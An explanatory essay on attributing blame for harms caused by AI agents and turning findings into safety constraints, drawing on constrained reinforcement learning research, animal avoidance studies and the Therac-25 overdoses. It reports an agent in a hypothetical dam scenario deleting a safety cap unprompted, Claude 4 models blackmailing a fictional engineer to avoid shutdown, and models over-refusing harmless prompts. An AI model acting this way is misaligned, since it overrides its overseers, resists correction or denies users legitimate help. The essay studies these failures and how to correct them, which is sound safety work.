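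*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* takes the opposite view, arguing that an agent's outputs are compliance rather than judgement, and that rules which treat agents as decision-makers shift accountability onto a subject that doesn't exist. It would hold the people who configure an agent responsible and make firms liable without proof of fault (strict liability). *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) warns that the machine can become a crumple zone that absorbs the blame while the people and institutions behind it stay out of view.

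"Compliance" is a good description of a gate agent that follows its schedule, but not of the planning agent, which deleted the cap without being told to. If blaming an agent means judging that it ignored a good reason not to act, the planning agent is to blame, because its input included the note about the village. If blame also implies that the agent deserves to suffer or should feel guilty, a record of its inputs and actions isn't enough to decide whether it is to blame.

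The developer can still be held responsible under either answer. Once Carro and Lagnado's participants knew what the developer had done, they gave the developer and the AI similarly high ratings as causes. The danger that *The Conscience Fallacy* describes is greatest when an account of the accident leaves the developer out. A report on the flood that blames the planning agent should therefore also identify who gave the agent permission to delete a safety rule.

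## Turning the finding into a constraint on future behaviour

Knowing who let the planning agent delete the cap helps to settle blame, but preventing another flood depends partly on working out which combinations of conditions could cause one. A harm can recur as long as any set of conditions sufficient to cause it can still occur together, so new constraints have to remove at least one condition from every such set.

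If two gates can each release 600, banning gate A from opening doesn't prevent a flood, because gate B and the missing cap are enough to cause one. With ten gates that can each release 60, the ban has to cover two, because any nine are enough. Restoring the cap works in every variant, because a flood always requires the cap to be missing. The table shows which bans would be just enough to prevent a flood if the cap is not restored.

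| Gates | Ban that would prevent a flood |
|---|---|
| Two of 300 | Either gate |
| Two of 600, together or an hour apart | Both gates |
| Ten of 60 | Any two gates |
| One of 400 and two of 200 | The large gate, or both small gates |

When the two flows arrive an hour apart, the NESS test does not count the late gate as a cause, but the ban still has to include it. An attribution covers only conditions that actually occurred, while a constraint must also cover those that could occur next time. A third gate of 600 that stayed shut on day 20 had no part in this flood but could cause the next one. A ban can even create a new sufficient set, because a planning agent that still has to produce the same amount of electricity may shift the banned gate's share to a gate that used to stay shut.

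Limiting each gate is an alternative to banning some of them. If ten gates are limited to 50 each, they can release at most 500 in total. This is safe, but adding an eleventh gate would allow an unsafe total. A cap on the total still works when gates are added.

The best place for a constraint may not be the most blameworthy action. Suppose a disk fault erased the cap. Gate A's agent then released 600 despite a message that the village would flood, while gate B's agent released 600 following its schedule. Gate A's agent is to blame, but if only that agent were corrected, gate B could still flood the village. Restoring the cap would stop both, even though nobody was at fault for losing it.

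### Constrained decision processes

An engineer can restore a cap by hand. A learning system needs the constraint in a mathematical form, and the usual one is a constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost to the ordinary reward:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ R(s, a)] while keeping E[Σ γᵗ C(s, a)] ≤ b

Here, s is the situation at step t and a is the action taken in it. R is the reward, C is the cost, γ is the discount, b is the limit, and E is the average over what might happen. At the dam, R could be the value of the electricity and C could be 1 whenever the release exceeds 500.

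A common way to solve this is to train the learner on R − λC, where λ is a penalty weight. After each round of training, λ rises if the average cost was above the limit and falls if it was below. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a game between the learner and an opponent who sets the weight.

The limit applies to an average, which is a problem when the harm is a catastrophe. If a flood counts as 1 unit of harm and the limit is 0.01, a policy that floods the village in one run out of a hundred satisfies the limit. A limit of 0 rules out any chance of a flood, but it may also rule out running the dam.

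The attribution determines what is given a cost in C. An overseer who holds the deletion responsible can attach a cost to deleting the cap. If the overseer attaches a cost only to the flood, the learner has to trace the flood back over twenty days, which discounting makes difficult. If the overseer attaches a cost only to opening gate A, the learner can get around the constraint by using gate B.

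### Learning a cost from verdicts on whole runs

Often nobody can write down C. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a car that leaves its lane. This may be right at low speed to avoid an animal but wrong at high speed on a clear road, so a fixed cost for time out of lane would be a poor guide. A person could still watch the whole drive and accept or reject it. The method learns a cost for each step from such verdicts, without access to the true cost or the limit.

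A neural network reads the run one step at a time and keeps a summary of what has happened so far. At each step it produces a factor p between 0 and 1. The product of the factors is the estimated probability that the run has not yet broken the constraint:

P(no violation) = p₀ × p₁ × … × pₜ

Training adjusts the factors until the products fit the verdicts. A step gets a factor near 1 if similar steps are common in accepted runs, and a low factor if they occur mainly in rejected ones. The method then defines the surrogate cost of a step, which stands in for the unknown true cost, as −log p. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so an ordinary constrained learner can use it:

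E[Σ −log p] ≤ −log d

The overseer chooses d, the share of runs that should be acceptable. Low and colleagues use 0.9, which gives a limit of about 0.105.

Suppose the network has learned from many simulated runs of the dam, and in one of them it assigns the deletion a factor of 0.25, the opening of the gates 0.4 and everything else 1, which makes the estimated probability that the run is acceptable 0.1. The deletion has a surrogate cost of 1.39 and the opening 0.92, for a total of 2.30, about 22 times the limit.

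The constraint on the sum is stricter than the original requirement. If 95% of runs have an estimated probability of 1 and the other 5% have 0.01, the average is just over 0.95, which is above 0.9. But the average surrogate cost is 0.23, more than twice the limit. The constraint therefore errs on the side of caution, provided the network's estimates are accurate.

The method assumes that later actions cannot undo a violation, so the estimate can fall during a run but never rise. This assumption fits a permanent harm such as a ruined house, but it would not fit an overseer who labels the dam unsafe whenever the cap is missing, because restoring the cap should then raise the estimate again.

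The timing of the labels also affects which action receives the cost. In their main experiments, Low and colleagues labelled each selected run at checkpoints every 5 or 20 steps, according to whether a violation had occurred by then. At the dam, the village would still be dry on day 19, so a checkpoint that day would record no violation. The network would have to keep its estimate near 1 until then, and almost the whole cost would move from the deletion to the opening of the gates. The network's summary could still record that the cap was missing, so it could penalise opening the gates only in that situation. But the learner would again have to carry the cost back twenty days to the deletion.

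### How well the learned costs worked

The experiments covered 12 tasks with simulated robots. In HalfCheetah, for example, a robot has to run as fast as possible while respecting a speed limit. The researchers had a true cost for each task and a limit of 25 per run, but used them only to produce the labels and score the results. The baseline in the table had the same information and used a simpler network to estimate the cost of each step and the limit separately.

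| Task | TraCeS: true cost | TraCeS: labelled runs | Baseline: true cost | Baseline: labelled runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 22.4 | 2,749 | 99.7 | 6,000 |
| Hopper | 17.1 | 2,993 | 284.2 | 6,000 |
| Walker2d | 24.1 | 5,735 | 16.7 | 6,000 |
| CarRun | 23.3 | 8,832 | 13.3 | 6,000 |

TraCeS had an average cost below 25 on all 12 tasks, while the baseline did so on only five. TraCeS needed fewer than half as many labels as the baseline on HalfCheetah, but more on CarRun and one other task. Low and colleagues suggest that the baseline was erratic because many different combinations of its estimates of the total cost and the limit fit the labels equally well. Adding the same amount to both estimates leaves its predictions unchanged.

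On HalfCheetah, safety reduced the reward to about a fifth below that of a standard learner with access to the true costs. That learner also exceeded the limit on five of the 12 tasks.

These tests were easier than learning from a real catastrophe. The label counts exclude the labelled runs that the researchers first used to prepare the network, although the network also stayed within the limit on all four tasks they tried without this preparation. The checkpoints also helped. With 5,000 labelled runs and a single verdict at the end of each, the average cost on HalfCheetah was 50.8, twice the limit, and one of the other three tasks also exceeded it slightly. The method also needs examples of violations to learn from, and Low and colleagues don't claim that it prevents violations during training. An overseer could therefore use it to learn from thousands of simulated floods, but not from a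 single real one.

### A useful cost need not be the true one

Low and colleagues call the learned costs "control-relevant safety surrogates" and explain that these surrogates do not recover the hidden true costs. With one verdict per run, giving the deletion a factor of 0.25 and the opening a factor of 0.4 predicts the same result as swapping the two factors. Only comparisons with other runs can distinguish these assignments. If simulated agents nearly always open the gates after deleting the cap, there may be few runs to compare.

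A surrogate can still produce safe behaviour. In the four tasks that Low and colleagues examined most closely, the learned costs tended to peak around when the total true cost passed 25, and steps with no true cost received below-average learned costs. That may be enough for a learner that only has to stay within the limit, but it is weaker evidence that a particular step was responsible.

A harmless step that often accompanies violations can also receive a penalty. Suppose the gate agents send a high-water warning before every large release. Warnings would be common in rejected runs and rare in accepted ones, so the learner might stop sending them. RUDDER, which also learns from predictors of the outcome, has the same weakness. More frequent labels help because they provide more comparisons between the parts of a run before and after a violation. When Low and colleagues moved the checkpoints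 from every 20 steps to every 100, with 1,000 labelled runs for each interval, the average cost on Walker2d rose from 22.6 to 28.0 and the reward fell by about 17%. Ant, another walking robot, showed no such decline.

### Constraints stated in words

After an investigation, the overseer usually knows more than just that the run was bad. The finding might be a sentence such as "once the cap is missing, do not open the gates". *From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that learns to apply such sentences.

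One part of the method compares the text of the rule with the run so far to check whether the run has broken the rule. A violation has a cost of 1. The other part gives smaller costs to the steps that led up to the violation. It predicts a total cost from the wording of the rule and divides it among those steps, based on how closely the run up to each step matches the rule.

In one example from a simulated grid, the rule is "After you touch lava, don't step on grass!" The agent crosses some grass, then lava, then bare floor, and finally steps on grass again. The method assigns a small penalty to the first patch of grass and a larger one to the lava, even though touching lava breaks no rule. The penalty also rises slightly as the agent approaches the second patch of grass. The lava corresponds to the deletion at the dam, which did no damage until something else happened. A method like this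 could therefore assign a penalty to day 0, where TraCeS with regular checkpoints would assign very little.

Dong and colleagues trained three learning algorithms on these costs and compared them with the same algorithms trained on the true cost, which arrived only when a violation ended the run. The table shows the proportion of runs that broke the rule.

| Algorithm | Grid: learned costs | Grid: true cost | Robot: learned costs | Robot: true cost |
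|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 28% | 61% | 19% | 26% |
| CPPO-PID | 28% | 40% | 11% | 35% |
| FOCOPS | 48% | 58% | 10% | 41% |

The learned costs did better than the true one in every case, probably because they warned the agent before the violation. When the researchers removed the costs for earlier steps, violations rose in five of the six comparisons. This is good evidence that early costs help, but even the best agents on the grid broke the rule in more than a quarter of runs.

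This is weaker evidence that the costs are assigned to the right steps, because training makes the step costs add up to the predicted total without comparing them with the true cost of any step. In one test, about 19% of the runs flagged as violations had not broken the rule.

*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) proposes a similar framework for language models. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the model learns what to avoid from good and bad examples. In one bad example, the model gives the wrong capital of France and insults the user. The error and the insult would need separate constraints, so a person or system still has to work out what was wrong with the example. The experiment was a small proof of concept in a text-based navigation game.

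### Forbidding the agent to cause harm

A penalty for the harm itself fails when the harm is overdetermined. Herlau (2022), in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, gives the example of a camper in a dry forest. A safe campsite is worth 10, and an unsafe one, which is easier to reach, is worth 20. Camping at the unsafe site burns down the forest, and there is a penalty of 100 if the forest burns. But a pyromaniac will burn it down anyway, so the camper ends up with −90 at the safe site and −80 at the unsafe one, and a learner that maximises reward chooses the unsafe site and starts the fire.

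Herlau's remedy is to apply the penalty only to the extent that the agent is to blame for something that caused the harm. A program finds the causes with the 2005 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, under which the unsafe campfire is a cause even with a pyromaniac about. It then measures the agent's blame for each one by how much the agent hastened it:

blame = 1 − T(action) / T(longest delay)

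T(action) is the expected time until the event given what the agent did, and T(longest delay) is the expected time if the agent had postponed the event as long as possible. If deleting the cap shortens the expected time until an excessive release from 1,000 days to 20, the blame is 1 − 20/1,000, or 0.98.

The program stores the longest delay available earlier in the run, so the planning agent would still be to blame on day 20 even if it had behaved perfectly since day 0. If the agent restored the cap on day 1, the expected time would return to about 1,000 days and the blame would disappear. Unlike some penalties based on a default action, this gives the agent a reason to undo its mistake.

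In the experiment, an ordinary learner chose the unsafe site and had an average return of −80, while Herlau's agent chose the safe one and averaged −90. Herlau's agent estimated its blame for an unsafe campfire at 0.989 and for the pyromaniac's fire at 0.002.

The forest burns down in both cases, so the agent has learned only to avoid helping cause the fire. The approach is more useful when every agent follows it. If both agents with gates of 600 refuse to be a cause of the flood, both gates stay shut and the village stays dry. A penalty that each agent could escape by blaming the other gate would not achieve this.

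Someone has to supply the causal model, however, and specify how events in the world set its variables. Herlau expects other definitions of cause to make little practical difference, but Halpern's modified definition could make some. It treats the campfire and the pyromaniac's fire as a single joint cause, so the program would need a rule for an agent that contributed only one of the two fires.

### Avoiding the catastrophe altogether

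All these methods learn from real or simulated harm, whereas Kim and colleagues infer constraints from safe conduct. If an expert repeatedly passes up an action that would have earned more, a constraint probably forbids it. Someone who watched the dam's operators hold the release at 500 even when electricity was expensive could infer the cap without seeing a flood.

However, this tends to forbid everything the expert did not do. If the expert never opened gate 7 because it was under repair, the learner might conclude that opening it is dangerous. Kim and colleagues reduce the problem by combining demonstrations of several tasks that share the same safety constraints, because experts with different goals try more of the safe options.

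*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) starts from a proof that trial and error cannot be enough. Suppose that in one world, one action earns a reward of 1 forever and another leads to a state that earns 0 forever, which Kosoy calls a trap. In a second world, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't safely find out, so every algorithm does badly in at least one of them.

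Kosoy's solution is an advisor to whom the agent can delegate any decision. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least some small chance of choosing the best action. The agent works through these steps:

1. It keeps a list of hypotheses about how the world works and what the advisor would do in it.
2. At regular intervals it picks one at random, in proportion to its probability, and plans the best course of action under it.
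3. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it. If not, it delegates the decision to the advisor.
4. It updates the probabilities and drops hypotheses that have become very unlikely.

Suppose the planning agent isn't sure whether the cap protects a village or is left over from old equipment. A competent advisor would never delete a cap that protects a village, so the agent has to delegate the decision. If the advisor deletes the cap, the agent can conclude that it was obsolete. If the advisor keeps leaving it alone, the agent gradually learns that it protects the village. The agent doesn't need a flood to find out in either case.

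Kosoy proves limits on both the agent's losses and the number of delegations. If the agent plans over a period 16 times as long, the limit on total losses grows eightfold, so the limit on average loss per step halves. The limit on delegations roughly doubles. The proof covers only a finite number of hypotheses, situations and actions. The agent can eventually do better than its advisor, who needs only a small chance of making the best choice.

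*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* removes the restriction to a finite number of situations. Its agent asks for help when its situation is unlike any it has seen, and otherwise relies on what the mentor did in similar ones. In exchange, the proof guarantees only that the agent performs nearly as well as the mentor. Relying on similar situations could fail at the dam if a request to delete a safety rule looked much like the hundreds of harmless configuration changes the supervisor had already approved.

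Both approaches also depend on the quality of the helper. The supervisor who muted the alarm would not meet Kosoy's condition, and an agent that trusted this supervisor could learn that muting alarms is safe. The condition is even harder to meet once a danger exists. If the cap is already missing, each day of delay risks a flood, so an advisor could fail the condition just by hesitating.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) uses no mentor and instead lets the agent abstain when its inputs look unfamiliar. It also proves that if every input is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to find out when acting would be worthwhile. Abstaining would have stopped the planning agent from deleting the cap. But abstaining would be a poor policy for the gate agents during a storm, when keeping every gate shut could send water over the dam.

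## What a wrong attribution does to the constraint, and how to repair it

A gate agent might also keep its gate shut in a storm because someone blamed the wrong action for an earlier flood. Any mistake in an attribution carries over into the constraint an overseer bases on it. The table gives examples from the dam, where the planning agent deleted the cap and two gates can each release 600.

| Mistake | Constraint | Possible result |
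|---|---|---|
| A harmless action gets the blame | The inspection agent may no longer run its morning check | Faults that the check used to catch go unnoticed |
| The true cause stays permitted | The planning agent may still delete safety rules | It deletes the next cap that limits electricity production |
| The ban is too broad | The planning agent may not change any setting | It can't correct a faulty water-level sensor |
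| The ban is too narrow | The planning agent may not delete the cap | It raises the cap from 500 to 5,000 |
| Only the last step gets a penalty | Gate agents lose reward for every large release | They hold back storm water until it runs over the dam |
| One of several joint causes is missing | Gate A may not open | Gate B releases 600 and floods the village |

Banning a harmless action often also leaves the true cause unrestricted, because an overseer who blames the morning check has no reason to look at the planning agent.

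### Why the mistakes last

Suppose the overseer bans the morning check, while the true cause still happens 100 times a year with a 1% risk of a flood each time. The chance of another flood within the year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A second flood would expose the mistake, but there is a 37% chance that no flood happens that year and the useless ban seems to have worked.

A quiet year is still some evidence for the ban. An overseer who was 60% sure that the ban had removed the danger should be 80% sure after one quiet year and 92% sure after two. But if the true cause carries a risk of only 1 in 10,000 each time, a quiet year is 99% likely even if the ban is useless, so the overseer should remain about 60% sure. A wrong attribution can therefore last longer when the catastrophe is rarer.

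A needless ban can last even longer. Once the morning check stops running, nobody collects evidence that the check was harmless. A learning system that gathers data only on the actions it takes has the same problem. Accidents eventually reveal that a constraint is too loose, but they don't reveal that a ban was unnecessary unless the ban itself does damage.

### What rats and dogs learn to avoid

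Animals also have to work out which event led to a harm. In an experiment that John Garcia and Robert Koelling published in 1966, rats drank sweet water while their licking set off lights and noise. Some rats were then shocked and others became ill. Garcia (1981) recalls that the shocked rats later avoided the bright, noisy water but not the sweet water, while the sick rats did the reverse. Garcia's team found the same pattern with food pellets: shocked rats avoided a particular size, and sick rats avoided a particular taste.

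Both cues had come before both punishments, so the rats' choice depended on which kind of cue tends to go with which kind of harm. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* notes that the original experiment lacked important controls, which later research supplied. Rats can connect a taste with an illness that begins hours later. Blaming taste for illness is a sensible bias for an animal that might eat something poisonous, but in some of these experiments X-rays caused the illness, and the rats gave up a harmless drink. Human investigators can have similar biases. An engineer who expects mechanical faults may look for one first and stop after finding a plausible candidate.

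Other experiments show that avoidance can outlast a real danger. The psychologist Richard Solomon and colleagues trained dogs to jump over a barrier when a buzzer warned of a shock. According to *Avoidance learning*, the dogs kept jumping at the buzzer long after the researchers had turned off the shocks for good.

This is partly because an animal that always escapes in time can't discover that the danger has gone. Wyrwicka (1980), in *Mechanisms of Motivation in Avoidance Behavior*, describes attempts to let animals discover this. When Solomon's team put a glass barrier in the way, the dogs stopped trying to jump, but they started again when there was no barrier. Another method kept animals on the grid for a few minutes without a shock. It worked quickly in one study, but a later researcher found that it sometimes had to be combined with brain stimulation.

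The most effective method was to leave the warning signal on after the animal made its escape response. In one study with dogs, this ended the avoidance after four sessions. Wyrwicka's explanation is that the response normally switches off an unpleasant signal, and this relief rewards the animal even when no shock would have followed. Something similar can happen after an accident if announcing a ban lets everyone treat the matter as closed.

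Lack of evidence doesn't fully explain why needless avoidance persists. *Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning Increase Vulnerability* describes rats of an anxious strain that avoided less by the end of a session without shocks, then avoided again on the first trial of the next. However, *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* found that earlier avoidance did not make rats worse at learning that a danger had passed. This suggests that good evidence can still correct needless avoidance if the animal gets it.

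In *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, people could avoid a shock just by clicking a button, and they tended to keep doing so after their fear had faded. A ban that places little burden on an organisation may likewise survive because nobody has a reason to challenge it.

A ban that is easy to follow can become harmful when circumstances change. In *Punishment*, Solomon (1964) reports preliminary observations of puppies that were swatted with a newspaper for eating horsemeat and rewarded for eating pellets. They would starve to death when horsemeat was the only food. Solomon argues more broadly that even mild punishment can suppress behaviour for a long time if the animal has another way to get what it wants. At the dam, gate agents could easily avoid large releases in dry weather by making small ones, then fail to make the large release that a storm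 required.

Solomon also notes that punishment is more effective the sooner it follows the act, so a penalty that arrives with the flood would mainly discourage the last step, opening the gates.

### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays, which required a much stronger beam. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment, and three microswitches reported its position to a computer. Earlier machines relied on hardware interlocks to prevent dangerous combinations of beam and equipment, but the Therac-25 replaced many of these interlocks with software checks.

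Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, describe six overdoses:

| Date and place | Explanation at the time |
|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | AECL's engineers said the suspected malfunction was impossible |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | A microswitch had failed |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | AECL ruled out the machine, and the hospital recorded the cause as unknown |
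| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | AECL's engineers suggested an electrical problem |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | A software error |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | Another software error |

In Hamilton, the machine stopped and displayed a message that it had delivered no dose. The operator pressed the key to proceed, as was normal after such interruptions, and the same thing happened four more times. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment.

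AECL could not reproduce the malfunction, but it suspected that a microswitch had briefly misreported the turntable's position. Its engineers simulated this error and found real weaknesses in the design. They changed the switches and the software that read them, and AECL told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. Yet AECL admitted in its final report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause".

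These two statements are hard to reconcile. If there was only a 1% chance that something other than the microswitch had caused the overdose, and the repair left that cause untouched, even perfect new switches could reduce the expected risk by a factor of at most 100. *The Therac-25 Incidents* suggests that AECL may have multiplied the failure probability of the microswitch by those of other safeguards. Such a calculation assumes that the failures are independent and leaves out software errors, which are hard to quantify.

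The claim also made the next accident harder to recognise. Three months after the repair, a patient in Yakima developed red stripes on her hip. According to Leveson and Turner, the hospital's physicist later wrote that AECL's claimed improvement in safety had kept the staff from believing it was an overdose. The staff X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL wrote that the machine could not have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases.

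In Tyler, an operator typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, then quickly corrected it. One part of the software had already read the "x" and missed the correction during the roughly eight seconds it took to set the magnets. Another part used the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position. The resulting overdose killed the patient five months later. AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine but could not reproduce the fault. The hospital resumed treatment, and four days later another patient received an overdose in the same way and died within three weeks.

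This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to repeat exactly what she had done. They found that the error depended on how quickly she edited the entry. An AECL engineer could not reproduce the error until Hager explained this.

Leveson and Turner think software probably caused the Hamilton overdose too, because it resembled the second Yakima overdose. If so, finding Hamilton's exact error would not necessarily have saved the patients in Tyler, where a different error caused the overdoses. The more important mistake was to look for one faulty part when the whole design depended on the software. In 1987 AECL announced a separate hardware circuit that would stop the beam after a single pulse if it detected an unsafe level of radiation. Leveson and Turner explain that this protected patients from many different hardware and software faults.

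AECL could have made such a change without the correct diagnosis. In September 1985, a consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent device to measure the turntable's position, and in November a Canadian regulator asked for more hardware interlocks. Both came before the first overdose in Yakima.

### When the labels or the lesson are wrong

A learning system can receive a wrong attribution as a wrong label. Low and colleagues train a network to turn verdicts on runs into a cost for each step. To test the effect of wrong verdicts, they flipped a proportion of them at random, so that safe behaviour counted as a violation and vice versa. The table shows the average true cost, which was supposed to stay at or below 25, and the change in reward. Each setting used 1,000 labelled runs.

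| Task | Cost: no flips | Cost: 5% flipped | Cost: 10% flipped | Cost: 20% flipped | Reward with 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 | 7% lower |
| Hopper | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 | 8% lower |
| AntRun | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 | 37% lower |
| CarRun | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 | 19% lower |

Low and colleagues call the method robust to moderate noise and say it tends to become more cautious as the labels get worse. AntRun and CarRun fit this description with up to 10% of labels flipped, as both cost and reward fell. Hopper does not, since its average cost exceeded the limit with only 5% flipped, though its results varied widely. With 20% flipped, the extra caution no longer kept average cost under the limit in three of the four tasks, even though they earned less reward.

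Random errors are a fairly mild test because they partly cancel out. If an overseer always blames the last step, every label contains the same mistake, and collecting more labels doesn't help. Automated attribution could easily introduce this kind of bias, since even strong models often miss the decisive step.

The method also assumes that the standard for a violation stays reasonably consistent. Low and colleagues give the example of operators who gradually become stricter, which may require recalibration. A supervisor could become stricter overnight after a flood, partly because of hindsight bias. The researchers tested a limit of 50 instead of 25, and the method stayed below it on all four tasks, but each learner trained under only one limit.

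A reward model can learn the wrong features even when its labels are correct. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien and colleagues (2023) trained reward models to predict which of two behaviours someone would prefer. Some models predicted well on new examples, but an agent that tried to maximise their reward behaved poorly. These models had learned features that merely accompanied the preferred behaviour, and the agent pursued those features.

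Language models can make a similar mistake when they learn to refuse harmful requests. Röttger and colleagues (2023) built a test called XSTest from 250 harmless prompts, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process, and 200 harmful ones for contrast. The model Llama 2 refused more than a third of the harmless prompts outright. It had apparently learned to react to certain words rather than to what the user wanted. In *OR-Bench* (Cui and colleagues, 2025), which tested many more models, the models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

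These models are old, and newer ones may do much better. But the mistake is still hard to notice in ordinary use, because when a model refuses, it gives no answer that could prove harmless. Pairs of prompts that share a word but differ in purpose help to show whether the model is refusing because of the word or the purpose, much as Garcia and Koelling tested taste separately from light and noise.

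### Training against the last failure

Anthropic had a chance to make a similar mistake with its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to prevent their own shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

- The training meant to make the models helpful and harmless had accidentally encouraged such behaviour.
- Other training, such as training for capabilities, had generalised badly.
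- Safety training had left a gap, and the models fell back on expectations from the text they first learned from, including science fiction about AI.

They concluded that the gap was largely responsible, because most of the relevant safety training had been chats without tool use. In a related test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems also reduced misbehaviour, and the reduction lasted through further reinforcement learning.

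This evidence supports the gap explanation but doesn't fully exclude the others, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. The further training also used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it couldn't show whether training for other capabilities had contributed.

The researchers first tried the obvious remedy of training the model on scenarios like the ones it had failed. The table shows how often versions of Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in tests involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The sizes are in tokens.

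| Training examples | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of these | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on scenarios similar to the test improved the test results but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. The advice examples were much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. Training on them still produced about the same test result with one twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model did best on an older version of the audit.

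The subject of the examples did little by itself to reduce misbehaviour. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues think the reasons in the examples matter more than the actions, though they say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

Training directly on the failed test also means that the test is no longer a useful warning. A planning agent that had practised thousands of cases of leaving water caps alone might pass every test about caps and still mute an alarm. Kutasov and colleagues therefore recommend judging a remedy by tests that differ from the training examples. They add that even a perfect score on those tests would not rule out harmful behaviour in other situations. Most of their experiments used small and medium-sized models.

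### Finding and repairing a bad constraint

An overseer can make later repairs easier by recording why each constraint exists. The record should name the harm, the action that seemed to cause it, the evidence, the remaining doubts and any result that would justify lifting the constraint. AECL's admission of uncertainty would have been much more useful to the hospital in Yakima than its figure for the improvement in safety. Keeping records takes staff time, and an honest record may help someone sue the company. Learned constraints are harder to document because they have no separate line in the program. The overseer would have to keep the training examples and labels that produced them, and correcting a learned constraint might mean retraining the system.

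**Simulation** can test a constraint by lifting the ban in some runs to see whether the harm returns, and keeping it in others to see whether the harm happens anyway. The simulation first has to reproduce the original accident, which AECL's engineers failed to do in both Hamilton and Tyler. If they had reproduced it, they could have checked whether the new switches prevented the overdose.

Simulation can require many runs. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 1%, an overseer needs about 300 runs without a flood. To be equally confident that it is below 1 in 10,000, the overseer needs about 30,000, each covering twenty days at the dam. A simulator may also behave differently from the real system. When clinics recreated the Therac-25 faults, the measured doses varied enormously between machines.

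Building every safeguard around a single explanation is also risky. After the Hamilton overdose, an investigator might have given the microswitch a probability of 70%, software 20% and other causes 10%, then updated these figures after each new report. The stripes in Yakima appeared after the microswitch was repaired, so they should have reduced confidence that it was the cause. A safeguard such as the single-pulse shutdown could protect patients under several explanations. This approach requires extra equipment and a longer investigation, and it causes more unnecessary stops. At the dam, a mechanical limit on total release would work whether an agent, a saboteur or a disk fault removed the cap, but it would also block a larger release that the operators needed in a storm.

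**Review dates** give someone a reason to look again at a ban that causes no complaints. The absence of accidents isn't enough reason to lift the ban, since it is also what one would expect if the ban were working. A trial would provide better evidence, but it could be dangerous. If there is a 20% chance that the banned action carries a 1% risk of a flood each time, allowing it 50 times has about an 8% chance of causing one. If a flood does 1,000 times as much harm as keeping the ban for a year, the expected harm from the trial equals that of about 79 more years of the ban. The trial makes sense only if another safeguard, such as a restored cap, would prevent the flood.

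Near misses can reveal a mistake without another catastrophe. The Therac-20, a related machine, had the same software error that caused the Tyler overdoses, but its independent hardware protection kept the beam from turning on when the error occurred, so nobody was hurt. At the University of Chicago, the machine's fuses blew whenever a new class of students began to use it. After hearing about the Therac-25, the physicist Frank Borger experimented with the students' unusual ways of editing the settings and traced the blown fuses to the software error.

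Near misses are usually more frequent than accidents. If a hidden fault causes a near miss in 10% of uses and a catastrophe in 1%, there is an 88% chance of at least one near miss within 20 uses, but only an 18% chance of a catastrophe. The overseer still has to recognise what the near miss means. The Chicago fuses had been blowing since the centre acquired the machine, and at first this looked like a nuisance.

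Sharing reports would have helped several Therac-25 hospitals that believed they were investigating the first incident of its kind because AECL had told them so or because nobody had told them otherwise. But collecting every warning can overwhelm the people who read them. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and an operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to such messages. Deciding which warnings to investigate requires staff who understand the machine and have time to repeat what the operator did.
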